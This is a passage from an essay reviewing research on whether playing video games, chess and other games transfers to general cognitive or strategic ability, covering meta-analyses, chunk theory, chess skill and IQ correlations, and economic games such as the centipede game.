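Even if the benefit exists, it may not be far transfer. Shooting games give people practice at spotting targets on a crowded screen, and many attention tests require much the same skill. In an experiment cited by Sala and colleagues, Adam Oei and Michael Patterson (2015) trained each person on one of four action games with different demands and found improvement only in the abilities that game exercised. This is what the common-elements theory predicts. Cong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of action video games on different attentional subnetworks*, report a similar pattern across 28 papers. The association with action games was strongest for alertness and weakest for executive control, the ability to resolve conflicts between competing responses.

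Reasoning matters more than attention for judging strategic ability, but the two teams hardly disagree about it because they have almost no data on how action games affect it. Bediou and colleagues dropped problem-solving from their training analysis because they had four results or fewer. Sala and colleagues had no reasoning results from experiments that compared action games with other games. Across all types of training experiment, Sala and colleagues found 31 results for reasoning, with an average effect of −0.14, or −0.02 without two outliers. The 0.34 effect for action games is therefore not evidence either way on whether they improve reasoning.

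### The 2026 review

Another meta-analysis, by Zhao and colleagues, appeared in *Acta Psychologica* in 2026. According to EMJ's *Video Games Linked to Better Cognitive Ability*, they found a modest but reliable link between playing video games and cognitive ability, but cautioned that much of the evidence was correlational. They described games as a potential aid, not a proven treatment, and called for more controlled trials.

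*Video games might modestly sharpen your memory and other cognitive skills*, from the Associated Press of Pakistan, appears to describe the same review in more detail. Time spent playing correlated weakly with overall cognitive ability, and memory was the only specific ability with a significant link. Controlled trials showed the smallest effects, and again only memory clearly improved.

This changes the picture less than the headlines suggest, partly because the weakest effects come from the trials, which are the studies that can show cause and effect. The trials' memory result has a precedent in Sala and colleagues, who found a training effect of 0.13 on memory (0.03 to 0.22). The correlation with memory is new, because they found no relation between hours of play and memory. EMJ also reports that neither the type of game nor the length of training made a significant difference, which counts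 against the idea that action games are special and that long training brings out their benefits.

### Pooling the meta-analyses

Video games are one of several activities that people have tried as general training for the mind. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) describe their earlier second-order meta-analysis, which pooled the evidence on all of these activities by averaging the results of meta-analyses rather than individual studies. It combined 14 non-overlapping meta-analyses with a total of 21,968 participants.

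A second-order meta-analysis is most useful for deciding whether one kind of training works better than another. Suppose the average benefit is 0.19 for music lessons and 0.08 for action games. Each average has some random error, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The analysis compares the actual difference between the averages with the difference expected from chance alone.

The table gives far-transfer estimates. Those in the middle column include every kind of control group and are not corrected for bias. Those in the right-hand column include only active control groups and are corrected for publication bias, with the number of samples in brackets.

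| Training | All control groups, uncorrected | Active control groups, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, typically developing children | 0.13 | 0.01 (15) |
| Working memory, children with learning disabilities | 0.12 | 0.02 (12) |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.00 (27) |
| Working memory, older adults | 0.13 | 0.01 (16) |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 (34) |
| Other video games, adults | 0.15 | 0.00 (6) |
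| Video games, older adults | 0.04 | −0.03 (4) |
| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 (17) |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.01 (3) |
| Games that involve physical exercise, older adults | 0.15 | −0.02 (8) |

The ten averages in the middle column have a standard deviation of about 0.04, and chance alone should produce about 0.05. Gobet and Sala therefore see no sign that any of these activities does better than the others, and their best estimate for each is the overall average, 0.12. When they use only active control groups and correct for publication bias, the overall average is 0.00. They conclude that the small apparent benefit comes from placebo effects and selective publication, not from what people practise. Near transfer remains in studies that control for placebo effects, and its size depends on the participants' age.

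The pooled result is strong, but the evidence is spread unevenly across types of training. Half of the samples with active control groups come from working-memory training and another quarter from action games. Only three come from chess, so the 0.01 in the chess row is a very rough estimate.

The corrected averages are also suspiciously similar. By Gobet and Sala's own figures, chance error should have made the variance among them about 20 times larger. Even if the true effect were zero, ten independent estimates would not normally all fall within 0.03 of zero, particularly when some rest on only three or four samples. The corrections probably pushed them closer together. This doesn't mean that far transfer exists, but the data can't support a figure as precise as 0.00. The average benefit is probably at most about 0.12, the uncorrected figure, which is already small.

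### Replies from the defenders

Researchers have publicly disagreed about the benefits of cognitive training. In 2014, 75 neuroscientists and psychologists signed an open letter objecting to the claims of companies that sell brain-training games. In response, 133 researchers wrote in a letter that there was "a large and growing body" of evidence for a benefit. Gobet and Sala single out a 2019 article by Shawn Green, a co-author of the action-game meta-analysis, and 47 other researchers as an example of misplaced optimism.

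One common defence is that each kind of training is different, so an average over all of them is meaningless. Gobet and Sala answer that this claim needs testing, and that people readily see differences that are not there. They borrow an example from a textbook by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, in which a computer generated the results of 30 studies of whether satisfied workers are more committed to their employers. All the results came from a single true correlation of 0.33, with samples of about 40 people, and the size of each organisation was assigned at random. The correlations still ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and 19 were significant. Among large organisations 83% of the studies were significant, compared with 50% among small ones, and it is easy to think of reasons for this difference even though it arose by chance.

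This is a good answer to anyone who picks out the successful studies afterwards and explains why they succeeded, but it works less well against someone who predicts in advance that a particular kind of training will work. The second-order analysis also compares only ten averages, so it could miss a modest advantage for one of them.

Another reply is that an active control group can hide a real benefit. Bediou and colleagues raise this possibility about their own data, because some of their control groups played *Tetris*. If a benefit were hidden this way, people who trained on shooting games should do better than people who played nothing. Sala and colleagues found no such benefit. The people who trained did slightly worse, by 0.12 (interval −0.25 to 0.01), though Sala and colleagues regard the negative sign as a statistical accident.

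The argument about length of training is harder to dismiss. Nearly all the action-game studies that lasted more than 30 hours come from one laboratory, so nobody yet knows whether other researchers would get the same results. Some groups might also gain more than healthy adults do. Bediou and colleagues cite experiments in which dyslexic Italian children read faster after playing action mini-games from a *Raving Rabbids* title, but not after playing slower ones. Sala and colleagues, who excluded clinical groups from their analysis, agree that people with impaired abilities deserve further study.

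### Experiments with strategy games

Strategy games come closer than shooters to exercising the abilities that Google wants its arena to measure. In a real-time strategy game such as *StarCraft* or *Rise of Nations*, players gather resources, build an economy and an army, scout an opponent whose moves they mostly cannot see, and decide when to attack, all without taking turns.

There are few training experiments with these games, and their results are mixed. Sala and colleagues describe two. Chandramallika Basak and colleagues (2008) had older adults play *Rise of Nations* and found some improvement in mental rotation, task switching and working memory. Meredith Minear and colleagues (2016) trained people on a real-time strategy game and found no effect on several measures of working memory, short-term memory, spatial ability and reasoning. Bediou and colleagues add a third, by Brian Glass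 and colleagues (2013), in which people who played *StarCraft* for 40 hours gained more cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch easily between tasks or ways of thinking, than people who played *The Sims 2*, a game about running a household.

The experiments disagree on working memory and spatial ability, where one found gains and another found none. Both studies that report on task switching found an improvement. A strategy game could plausibly train that skill, because the player constantly switches between managing a base and fighting a battle elsewhere. But the transfer would be fairly near, and these are single experiments in a field with publication bias.

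The pooled figures leave open whether training on strategy games transfers to other abilities, because Sala and colleagues grouped these games with *Tetris* and *The Sims*. Training on games in this group had an average effect of 0.13 compared with playing nothing (interval 0.07 to 0.18). The effect on reasoning was 0.08 and could easily be zero. With active control groups and a correction for bias, Gobet and Sala's estimate for such games is 0.00, based on only six samples.

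A larger gap in this research is that the tests do not involve other people. Rotating a shape, remembering a list and switching between two rules have fixed answers, so they measure little of broad strategic ability. To measure that, researchers could teach *StarCraft* to one group and *The Sims* to another, then have everyone bargain over a price, bid in an auction and play an unfamiliar board game. The weak results for reasoning make a large gain unlikely, but some transfer from *StarCraft* to the auction would not be surprising, because both require players to guess what a rival is hiding.

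## Why players' skill stays in their game

No training experiment lasts as long as a serious player's practice, so judging the effects of long practice depends partly on a theory of what practice changes. The leading theory, which psychologists developed mostly by studying chess, is that players learn a huge number of patterns from their game and what to do when they see one. If that is most of what they learn, thousands of hours of chess will make them much better at chess and barely better at anything else.

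### Chunks and the moves they suggest

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found fewer differences between the thinking of chess masters and that of weaker players than one might expect. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) summarises his finding that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, or perhaps fewer. But masters spent their time on good moves, while weaker players worked through the consequences of bad ones. Masters could also look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly.

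Chase and Simon explained the masters' memory with chunks, which are groups of things that memory handles as a unit. An English reader remembers the word "elephant" as one item rather than eight letters. A master sees a castled king, the three pawns in front of it and the knight beside them as one item rather than five pieces. Masters, like other people, can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, but because each item can be a group of several pieces, seven items cover much of a chessboard.

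Chunks also explain why masters look at better moves. Players associate each pattern with the plans that tend to work when it appears. When they see a king hemmed in by its own pawns, for instance, they look for a rook check along the back row. They then calculate only the few moves that come to mind. If each side has 30 legal moves at every turn, looking two moves ahead for both players means checking 30 × 30 × 30 × 30, or 810,000, sequences, while a player who considers only three sensible moves at each turn has to check 81.

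A common estimate is that chess masters know about 50,000 chunks, roughly the number of words a college-educated person knows. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the figure was less than half of that, because players might store a pattern only once and recognise it in either colour and anywhere on the board. Simon and Chase also estimated that high-level skill takes about 10,000 hours of practice and study. Their two estimates imply a rate of five chunks an hour. At that rate, a child would learn about 150 patterns in a 30-hour school course, all of them patterns of chess pieces.

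### Recalling real and scrambled positions

Chase and Simon tested a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. Some positions came from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, and others from endings, with 12 to 15. Chase and Simon also scattered the pieces of some real positions at random. The table gives the average number of pieces each player put on the right square at the first attempt. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996), Gobet and Simon estimated the table's figures for scrambled boards from the original graph.

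| Player | Middle game | Ending | Scrambled middle game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Club player | 8 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |

The master's lead disappeared on the scrambled boards, which suggests that he did not simply have a better memory. The study tested only three players, but many later experiments have confirmed that strong players remember real positions far better than weak ones.

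To find the chunks, Chase and Simon timed the players as they put the pieces back. The players placed pieces in quick bursts separated by pauses of more than two seconds, and Chase and Simon treated each burst as a chunk. Pieces within a burst usually defended each other, stood side by side, or matched in type or colour. Pieces on either side of a pause were related about as often as chance would predict. The master produced 77 chunks of two or more pieces, and over three-quarters were of three familiar kinds: pawn chains, castled kings, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

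The master recalled 7.7 chunks per middle-game position and the beginner 5.3, which does not fit the idea that everyone can hold the same number of chunks. The master's chunks were only about 30% larger on average, so more of his lead came from extra chunks than from bigger ones. Chase and Simon suggested that he might link chunks into some larger structure or fill gaps from his general knowledge of chess.

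Template theory, a later extension of their idea, supplies such a structure. A template is a large stored outline of a familiar type of position, with some pieces fixed and some squares left open for details. *Expert Chess Memory*, a replication of the 1973 study, supports the two-second rule for finding chunks. Its masters used substantially larger chunks than the 1973 master did, which was one reason for adding templates to the theory.

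### The small advantage on scrambled boards

Stronger chess players remember random positions slightly better than weaker players do, although psychology textbooks repeated for years that experts lose their whole advantage when the material is random. Gobet and Simon gathered 13 chess experiments, with between 3 and 40 players each, and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's study. The advantage was about one extra piece for every 400 Elo points, compared with about five on real positions. It did not seem to come from guessing, because strong players put no more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players.

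Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, looked for the same effect in other fields, including music, programming and sport. Across 45 studies with 1,401 participants, experts recalled random material better than novices in 49 of 55 comparisons. In the 24 studies that reported enough data (903 people), the correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, with an interval of 0.29 to 0.51. Correcting for publication bias reduced the correlation to 0.29.

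On the chunk account, masters remember scrambled boards better because a few familiar patterns turn up by accident, and masters know more patterns to spot. Their advantage counts against theories on which experts remember positions mainly by grasping the overall plan, since a random position has no plan. But a simpler possibility is that strong players have slightly better memories for everything. Gobet and Simon dismissed it in 1996 because the few studies they knew of had found chess players no better than other people at remembering things outside chess. By 2017 Sala and Gobet had pooled more evidence and found that chess skill did correlate with short-term and working memory. So the advantage on scrambled boards could come from chunks, a better memory, or both.

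### Familiar patterns in unfamiliar places

Moving a familiar pattern to the wrong part of the board is a better test, because a good general memory should work equally well anywhere. The Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma divided real chess positions into quarters and swapped two of them. *Recall of random and distorted chess positions* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) reports that his players remembered the untouched quarters well but did worse on the swapped ones than on random positions.

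Players might have ignored the swapped quarters because they looked wrong. Saariluoma therefore built new boards from quarters of four different games, keeping each quarter in its original place. Players recalled these boards about as well as real positions. They seem to remember local patterns on particular squares, even without a sensible overall position.

Gobet and Simon extended this work by flipping chess positions from left to right, so that a king castled on one side appeared on the other. Apart from castling rights, the flipped position is the same chess problem, with the best moves mirrored. A player who had stored only relations, such as "this pawn defends that bishop", should remember both versions equally well.

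Gobet and Simon first simulated the recall of chess positions with a computer program that learned chunks from grandmaster games, each tied to exact squares. On average the program recalled 65% of the pieces in normal positions and 53% in mirrored ones. On random positions it never got above 23%. They then tested 25 players, from club players to masters, and found that mirroring impaired their recall too. They concluded that each chunk is a specific pattern in a specific place. Recall fell only partly, so much of a player's knowledge survives mirroring. But since some chess skill fails to carry over even to mirrored chess positions, it is not surprising that school chess does little for arithmetic.

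### Specialists and changed rules

Recall is only an indirect measure of playing skill. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, tested both recall and problem-solving in expert chess players who were about equally strong overall but specialised in different openings, the first phase of a game. With their own openings, the experts recalled positions and solved problems about as well as players one standard deviation stronger. If a standard deviation in chess skill is about 200 Elo points, as researchers often assume, the stronger player would score 76% of the points against the weaker one.

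In unfamiliar types of position, the experts also considered more moves and calculated less far ahead than in familiar ones, as one would expect from people who know fewer patterns that suggest a good move. Bilalić and colleagues concluded that the search for general problem-solving strategies to teach future experts is unlikely to succeed.

That goes somewhat beyond the result. One standard deviation is a large effect for a change of opening, but strong and weak players can be four or more standard deviations apart. A specialist outside their openings still plays far better than a novice, so most of a strong player's skill carries over from one opening to another. The chunk account allows for this, because patterns from endings and common attacks turn up whatever the opening. The idea that strong players also have good general methods allows for it too.

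Familiar patterns can also hurt performance. *Inflexibility of experts--reality or myth?* tested chess players on problems that had a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution stopped even experts from finding the better one, and lowered their performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. Stronger experts were less affected, apparently because they knew more. This does not fit the simple view that practice makes people rigid.

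Changing the rules of a game tests the same thing more directly, because a response that used to be right may now be wrong. According to *Expertise as mental set*, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg (1989) found that expert bridge players had more trouble than novices adapting to a version of bridge with a different bidding procedure. The paper also cites a finding that expert accountants were less likely than novices to correctly apply a new tax rule they had just read about, which disallowed some standard business deductions.

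These results fit the chunk account well. If bridge had mainly trained the experts' reasoning, they should have adjusted to the new bidding faster than anyone. But experts also have more to lose, since a change in bidding can't disrupt habits that a beginner doesn't have. Experts could also have more trouble adapting and still play better than the novices afterwards.

### Games as exercise for general abilities

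The rival theory is that playing a game strengthens the general abilities it uses, such as working memory and planning. Gobet and Sala list three versions of this idea. In the first, the brain reshapes itself with use. In the second, complex skills consist of small mental steps that many tasks share. In the third, games teach people how to learn, so they pick up new tasks faster.

If playing a game strengthens a general ability, the benefit should reach every task that uses that ability, even one that looks nothing like the game. If players instead learn chunks, meaning familiar patterns from the game, the benefit should shrink quickly as tasks become less like the game.

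Working memory training is a useful test of transfer because it exercises a general ability directly. Compared with active control groups, it raised scores on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations, whereas Sala and Gobet found a gain of 0.05 on less similar skills (interval −0.05 to 0.15). If working memory and reasoning correlate at 0.5, entirely because better working memory improves reasoning, a true gain of 0.44 in working memory should raise reasoning by about 0.22, well above the interval. The training probably mostly taught people ways of doing memory tasks and barely changed their working memory capacity.

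An experiment that Gobet and Sala describe supports this reading. Researchers taught people a visualisation strategy for the n-back task, in which the participant watches a series of items and says when one matches the item a set number of steps earlier. The strategy improved some measures of performance on new n-back tasks but did not help with memory tasks with a different structure.

Gobet and Sala argue from such evidence that the general theories are false, because they predict far transfer and there is none. This is a fair response to anyone who promises large benefits from a short course. But they are too quick to reject the idea that games teach people how to learn. That theory is about how fast someone improves at a new task, which a single test after training measures poorly.

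The decline of transfer with distance is also weaker support for the chunk account than it looks. Any theory based on overlap between tasks would fit it, and researchers may identify the overlap only after they find transfer. The mirrored and swapped boards provide stronger evidence because the chunk account specifies the shared elements before the experiment.

Comparisons of people with many years of experience give mixed evidence on transfer. *The Game of Bridge as an Exercise in Working Memory and Reasoning* compared 50 bridge players aged 55 to 91 with 50 non-players. The players did better at working memory and reasoning, which bridge uses, but not at vocabulary or reaction time. The exercise theory predicts this pattern, but selection could also produce it if people with better working memory and reasoning are more likely to play bridge.

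Meier, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical expertise*, compared 115 experts in mathematics with 109 novices of similar age, gender and education. The experts were better at remembering mathematical material presented in a meaningful form and more creative in mathematics, but no more creative in general. Mathematics is a much broader field than chess, so this is decent evidence that even long training can leave a general ability unchanged. However, the finding concerns only creativity and provides little evidence about reasoning or planning.

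### What patterns leave out

Chunk theory explains chess players' memory for positions better than it explains the rest of their skill, but patterns may not fully explain even that memory. Lane and Chang, in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, argue that strong players remember more partly because they understand more, using concepts as well as familiar arrangements of pieces.

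A concept may transfer to more activities than a pattern does. "Look for your opponent's best reply before you move" makes sense in checkers, in a strategy video game and in a negotiation, whereas an arrangement of pawns around a king is useful only in chess. Chess lessons clearly improved mathematical problem-solving in only one school experiment, which taught problem-solving rules explicitly. Most players may never describe their habits in such general terms, or think of using them away from the board.

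Chunk theory also gives little basis for predicting how quickly a master of one game would learn a related one. Chess chunks would be almost useless in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, which has a larger board and lets players return captured pieces to the game. If a chess master still learned shogi faster than an equally clever newcomer to board games, something other than chunks would have to explain it, such as a habit of checking for threats or practice at calculating several moves ahead.

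## Whether strong players are more intelligent or better strategists elsewhere

Patterns learned from chess are of little use away from the board, but the people who learn them may already differ from other people. If they do, a chess rating can help predict a stranger's other abilities even though chess lessons would not improve those abilities.

### Chess players and non-players

The estimate that chess players are half a standard deviation ahead of non-players comes from Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues (2017), in *Checking the “Academic Selection” argument*. They tested the psychologist Anders Ericsson's argument that scientists and other experts may do well on intelligence tests only because universities choose their students with similar tests. Chess has no entrance exam, so by this argument chess players should be no more intelligent than anyone else.

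Across seven studies with 485 participants, Sala and colleagues found that chess players scored 0.49 standard deviations higher than non-players (interval 0.26 to 0.72). This places the average player at the 69th percentile of the comparison groups. A randomly chosen player would outscore a randomly chosen non-player about 64% of the time.

The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Only one study, of 27 titled players in 1987, did not match the two groups on education, and without it the gap falls to 0.38 (0.10 to 0.66). Several studies gave the same people more than one test, and merging those results gives a gap of 0.39. Sala and colleagues found little sign of publication bias, but it is hard to detect with only seven studies.

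Matching the groups on education also changes the meaning of the gap of 0.49 standard deviations, which is about 7 IQ points. In five studies of chess players that reported full IQ scores, the average was 120.5, about 20 points above the general population. Volunteers for chess research may be more intelligent than the average hobbyist, but much of the difference between 7 and 20 points probably arises because the non-players in the matched studies were also well educated. Matching is sensible for ruling out schooling as the explanation, but it discards information that would help in guessing the ability of a stranger who plays chess, because chess players are probably more likely than average to be well educated.

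### Strong players and weaker players

A rating system such as Game Arena's ranks players against one another rather than comparing them with non-players, so the more useful question about people is whether better chess players are also more intelligent. In 2007 Ericsson and two co-authors wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that IQ does not correlate with expert performance in fields such as chess, music, sports and medicine.

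*The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and cognitive ability. The correlation was almost the same for fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory, processing speed and knowledge gained from experience. For full IQ tests, the average was only 0.10 and the true value could easily be zero, but this was based on just six results. One of them was −0.51, from a group of elite young players, and without it the average was 0.24.

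Two years later the team found that it had misapplied a formula for weighting studies that test the same people several times. Its correction, *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2018), lowered the average correlation to 0.22. The correlations with fluid reasoning and short-term memory remained statistically significant, but those with processing speed and acquired knowledge did not.

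Squaring the correlation of 0.22 shows that cognitive ability accounts for about 5% of the variation in chess skill. The other 95% has to come from practice, age, interest, luck and errors of measurement. For example, a 2007 study by Gobet and Campitelli found that players who took up chess by the age of 12 had a 24% chance of reaching international level, compared with 2% for those who started later.

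The same correlation limits what we can infer from one person's rating. If a player's chess skill is two standard deviations above the average player's, the best guess is that their cognitive ability is 0.44 standard deviations above the average player's, or between 6 and 7 IQ points. But if both measures follow bell curves, the 95% range runs from about 22 points below the average player to 35 points above. Ratings are more useful across many people. Someone who picked the better player from each of a hundred random pairs would pick the one with higher cognitive ability about 57 times.

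The correlation also depends on the type of ability. Chess skill correlated at 0.35 with numerical ability, 0.19 with verbal ability and only 0.13 with visual and spatial ability, which is surprising for a game about arranging pieces on a board. Burgoyne and colleagues suggest that chess and mathematics both involve evaluating a problem and putting steps in the right order to reach a goal.

### Beginners and experts

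The link between chess skill and fluid reasoning was much stronger in some groups than in others. The table gives the 2016 figures. The last column shows the chance that, in a random pair, the better chess player also has the higher reasoning score, assuming both are normally distributed.

| Group | Correlation with fluid reasoning | Variation explained | Better player also reasons better |
|---|---|---|---|
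| Children and teenagers | 0.32 | 10% | 60% |
| Adults | 0.11 | 1% | 54% |
| Players without a rating | 0.32 | 10% | 60% |
| Players with a rating | 0.14 | 2% | 54% |
| Average rating below 2000 | 0.10 | 1% | 53% |
| Average rating 2000 or more | −0.10 | 1% | 47% |

Neither figure in the last two rows is distinguishable from zero. Players rated above 2000 are usually considered experts, so among experts a higher rating may be no evidence of better reasoning.

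It is hard to tell whether age or skill is responsible for the pattern, because every adult in these samples had a rating and most of the young players did not. The studies also measured chess skill differently in rated and unrated players. They used tournament ratings for rated players and a test for nearly all the others. In one study, players taking the test looked at a position and predicted the best next move. Beginners probably solve such puzzles by reasoning, so it is not surprising that the results resemble those of a reasoning test.

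Restriction of range also complicates the comparison. If everyone in a sample plays about equally well, there are few differences in skill for ability to explain. The ranked players' ratings had an average standard deviation of 148 points, compared with 200 in the Elo system as a whole. A standard correction for this raises the correlation between ability and skill among ranked players from 0.14 to about 0.19, which closes only about a quarter of the gap with unranked players.

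Ericsson instead argued that expert players acquire skills that gradually take over from general ability. One of Burgoyne's co-authors similarly suggested in Michigan State University's *Study links intelligence and chess skill* that practice may let people get around the limits of their ability, though perhaps not in every activity. An earlier study of skilled pianists found that working memory still predicted how well they played music at first sight. Research on jobs also counts against a general rule, because intelligence predicts performance about as well among experienced workers as among new ones. Chess may be unusual in how much a player can prepare in advance.

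### How selection produces these results

Sala and Gobet attribute chess players' advantage to selection, and people who find chess hard are probably also more likely to quit. A child who loses every game at the club for a year is likely to stop coming, so many of the players who found chess hardest have left by the time researchers test the club's adults.

Selection could also explain why ability predicts so little among experts. Height is a poor guide to which professional basketball player will score most, because almost all of them are tall. Something similar can happen in chess even if ability never stops mattering. Suppose that a rating is the sum of ability and practice, each scored from 0 to 10, and that every combination is equally common. The correlation between ability and rating is 0.71 across all players, but only 0.50 among those rated at least 14. Players in this group are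 cleverer than average, because nobody with an ability below 4 can reach 14. Among these players, the cleverest also tend to have practised least, because someone with 10 for ability needs only 4 for practice.

The clearest sign that intelligence comes before chess skill is that the two are linked even among beginners. In a study by Anique de Bruin and colleagues (2014), children who had just started chess took a chess test and an intelligence test, and their scores correlated at 0.47. They had played too little for chess to have made much difference to their intelligence. The study had only 21 children, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.75.

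### New games and familiar ones

If ability matters most to beginners, a game that nobody in the group has played should test ability better than one that some have practised for years. Suppose that on the first day, differences in ability and luck each contribute a standard deviation of 10 points to people's scores. Scores then correlate with ability at 10/√(10² + 10²), or 0.71. Ten years later, some people have played every day and others hardly at all, and these differences in practice contribute a standard deviation of 30 points. The correlation falls to 10/√(10² + 10² + 30²), or 0.30, even though ability affects scores as much as before.

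Casual video games, whose simple rules people can learn in minutes, come close to this. According to the *Corrigendum* to *Cognitive training with casual video games*, Baniqued and colleagues (2013) found that scores on a set of these games correlated highly with tests of reasoning and working memory. The games predicted both abilities about equally well, and a statistical analysis grouped some of the games together as measures of similar skills. Some participants may have played similar games before, so the result does not isolate the effect of novelty. Still, it contrasts with the finding of Sala and colleagues that video game skill and cognitive ability are only weakly related.

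Averaging scores across several games would also give a better measure of reasoning. Suppose ten games each correlate with reasoning at only 0.4 and have nothing else in common, so that they correlate with one another at 0.16. A person's average over the ten games then correlates with reasoning at 0.81, because luck and knacks for particular games largely cancel out. A good average can therefore be a strong sign of ability even if each score is a weak one, provided that nobody has practised the games much. Some tests of AI systems use unfamiliar games to limit the effect of practice.

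Habitual play is a much worse guide to cognitive ability. Unsworth and colleagues (2015) first compared people who played video games for at least five hours a week with people who did not play. The players did better on tests of fluid intelligence, attention control and working memory. When the researchers included participants at every level of play, they found only four correlations between gaming experience and cognitive ability, all fairly weak.

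Comparing extremes makes a weak link look substantial. If hours of play correlated with reasoning at just 0.10, the tenth of people who play most would score about 0.35 standard deviations higher on average than the tenth who play least. That is roughly the gap that Sala and colleagues found between players and non-players. Both figures are correct, but the correlation better shows that playing three hours a week instead of two indicates almost nothing about someone's reasoning.

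Green, Kattner and colleagues (2017), in *Playing Some Video Games but Not Others Is Related to Cognitive Abilities*, objected to Unsworth's conclusion. The group included Bediou and Bavelier, who also worked on the favourable meta-analysis of action games. They think the type of game matters, so adding up hours of shooters, puzzles and farming games could hide a real link with cognitive ability. That is a reasonable objection to the measure, but the link could exist entirely because people with stronger cognitive abilities are drawn to shooters.

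New games have drawbacks as tests too. Someone who has never held a controller will do badly at an unfamiliar video game however well they reason. A high chess rating also indicates persistence, since nobody reaches 2400 without years of work, while a first attempt at a new game does not. An employer might care more about persistence than about a few points of IQ.

### Planning, reflection, patience and risk

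Intelligence tests leave out much of what people mean by strategy. In *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić (2025) chose tasks that seemed closer to what chess players do at the board. They compared 25 Argentine chess players, who had an average rating of 2405 and included seven grandmasters, with 25 psychology students of similar age and sex.

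The planning test was the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people work out how to move three balls between three pegs to match a picture. The reflection test had three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The ball costs 5 cents.

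The tests of patience and risk had no correct answers. One question offered $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month. Others offered a certain result or a gamble, such as $1,000 for sure or a 90% chance of $5,000. That gamble's expected value, or average payoff, is $4,500. Another choice was between losing $50 for sure and a 10% chance of losing $800, which is an average loss of $80.

| Measure | Chess players | Students | Bayes factor |
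|---|---|---|---|
| Planning problems solved | 98% | 72% | 96 |
| Reflection problems solved | 69% | 25% | 1,115 |
| Chose the larger, later payment | 49% | 24% | 901 |
| Took a gamble worth more than the sure gain | 59% | 40% | 4.5 |
| Refused a gamble worth less than the sure gain | 82% | 78% | 0.45 |
| Refused a gamble worse than the sure loss | 72% | 56% | 1.5 |

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the groups differ than if they do not. A factor of 96 is strong evidence of a difference, and 1.5 is almost none. The chess players were clearly ahead in planning, reflection and patience. The evidence that they follow expected value more closely is weak.

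The 2017 meta-analysis had already included the data on reflection and planning, where the gaps of 1.54 and 1.23 standard deviations were the largest and third-largest of its 19 results. So the 2025 paper's results for those two abilities add nothing to the overall estimate of 0.49, but its results for patience and risk are new.

Campitelli and colleagues attribute the size of the gaps to their choice of tasks that share mental steps with chess. The players were also exceptionally strong, and the comparison group came from a single psychology course. The reflection questions involve arithmetic, and Burgoyne and colleagues found that chess skill was more closely related to numerical ability than to anything else they examined. Some players may also have seen the bat-and-ball puzzle before. A student who is short of money has a good reason to take $3,400 now rather than wait for more, so that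 choice may not show impatience.

Motivation is another possible cause. Unterrainer and colleagues had given the Tower of London to chess players in 2006 and found that the players spent much longer planning before they moved, so perhaps they were simply trying harder. They repeated the test in 2011 with a time limit. The three studies had these results:

| Study | Average rating of players | Time limit | Players' lead in standard deviations |
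|---|---|---|---|
| Unterrainer and colleagues, 2006 | 1683 | No | 0.72 (0.05 to 1.39) |
| Unterrainer and colleagues, 2011 | 1809 | Yes | 0.25 (−0.34 to 0.84) |
| Campitelli and colleagues | 2405 | No | 1.23 (0.54 to 1.92) |

The time limit may have removed an advantage that came from effort, or stopped the players from using their skill, since looking ahead takes time in chess too. The 2011 study also matched its groups on general intelligence, which alone could have shrunk the gap. With 25 or 30 people in each group, the intervals overlap so much that chance could explain most of the difference between the studies.

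### Games that depend on other people

None of these tasks has an opponent, so even a perfect score would not show broad strategic ability. Economists have games that test it more directly, and two of the best known, the centipede game and the beauty contest, show why a good chess player's habits might not be enough.

In one version of the centipede game, Anna and Ben take turns. Anna can end the game at once by taking $4 and leaving Ben $1, or she can pass. Each pass doubles both amounts and hands the choice to the other player:

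| Turn | Who chooses | Taker gets | Other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | $4 | $1 |
| 2 | Ben | $8 | $2 |
| 3 | Anna | $16 | $4 |
| 4 | Ben | $32 | $8 |

If Ben also passes on the fourth turn, the game ends with $64 for Anna and $16 for him.

A chess player might work backwards from the end. On the last turn, Ben does better by taking $32 than by passing and getting $16. Anna can foresee this, so she should take $16 on the third turn, because passing would leave her with $8. Ben can foresee that, so he should take $8 on the second turn instead of ending up with $4. Anna should therefore take $4 at the start. Economists call this reasoning backward induction. It leaves the players with $5 in total, although $80 was available.

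Suppose Anna isn't sure that Ben reasons this way, and thinks he will pass on the second turn with probability p. If she passes first and plans to take the money on her next turn, she can expect 16p + 2(1 − p) dollars, which is more than $4 whenever p is greater than one in seven. So she should pass unless she is quite confident that Ben will take the money.

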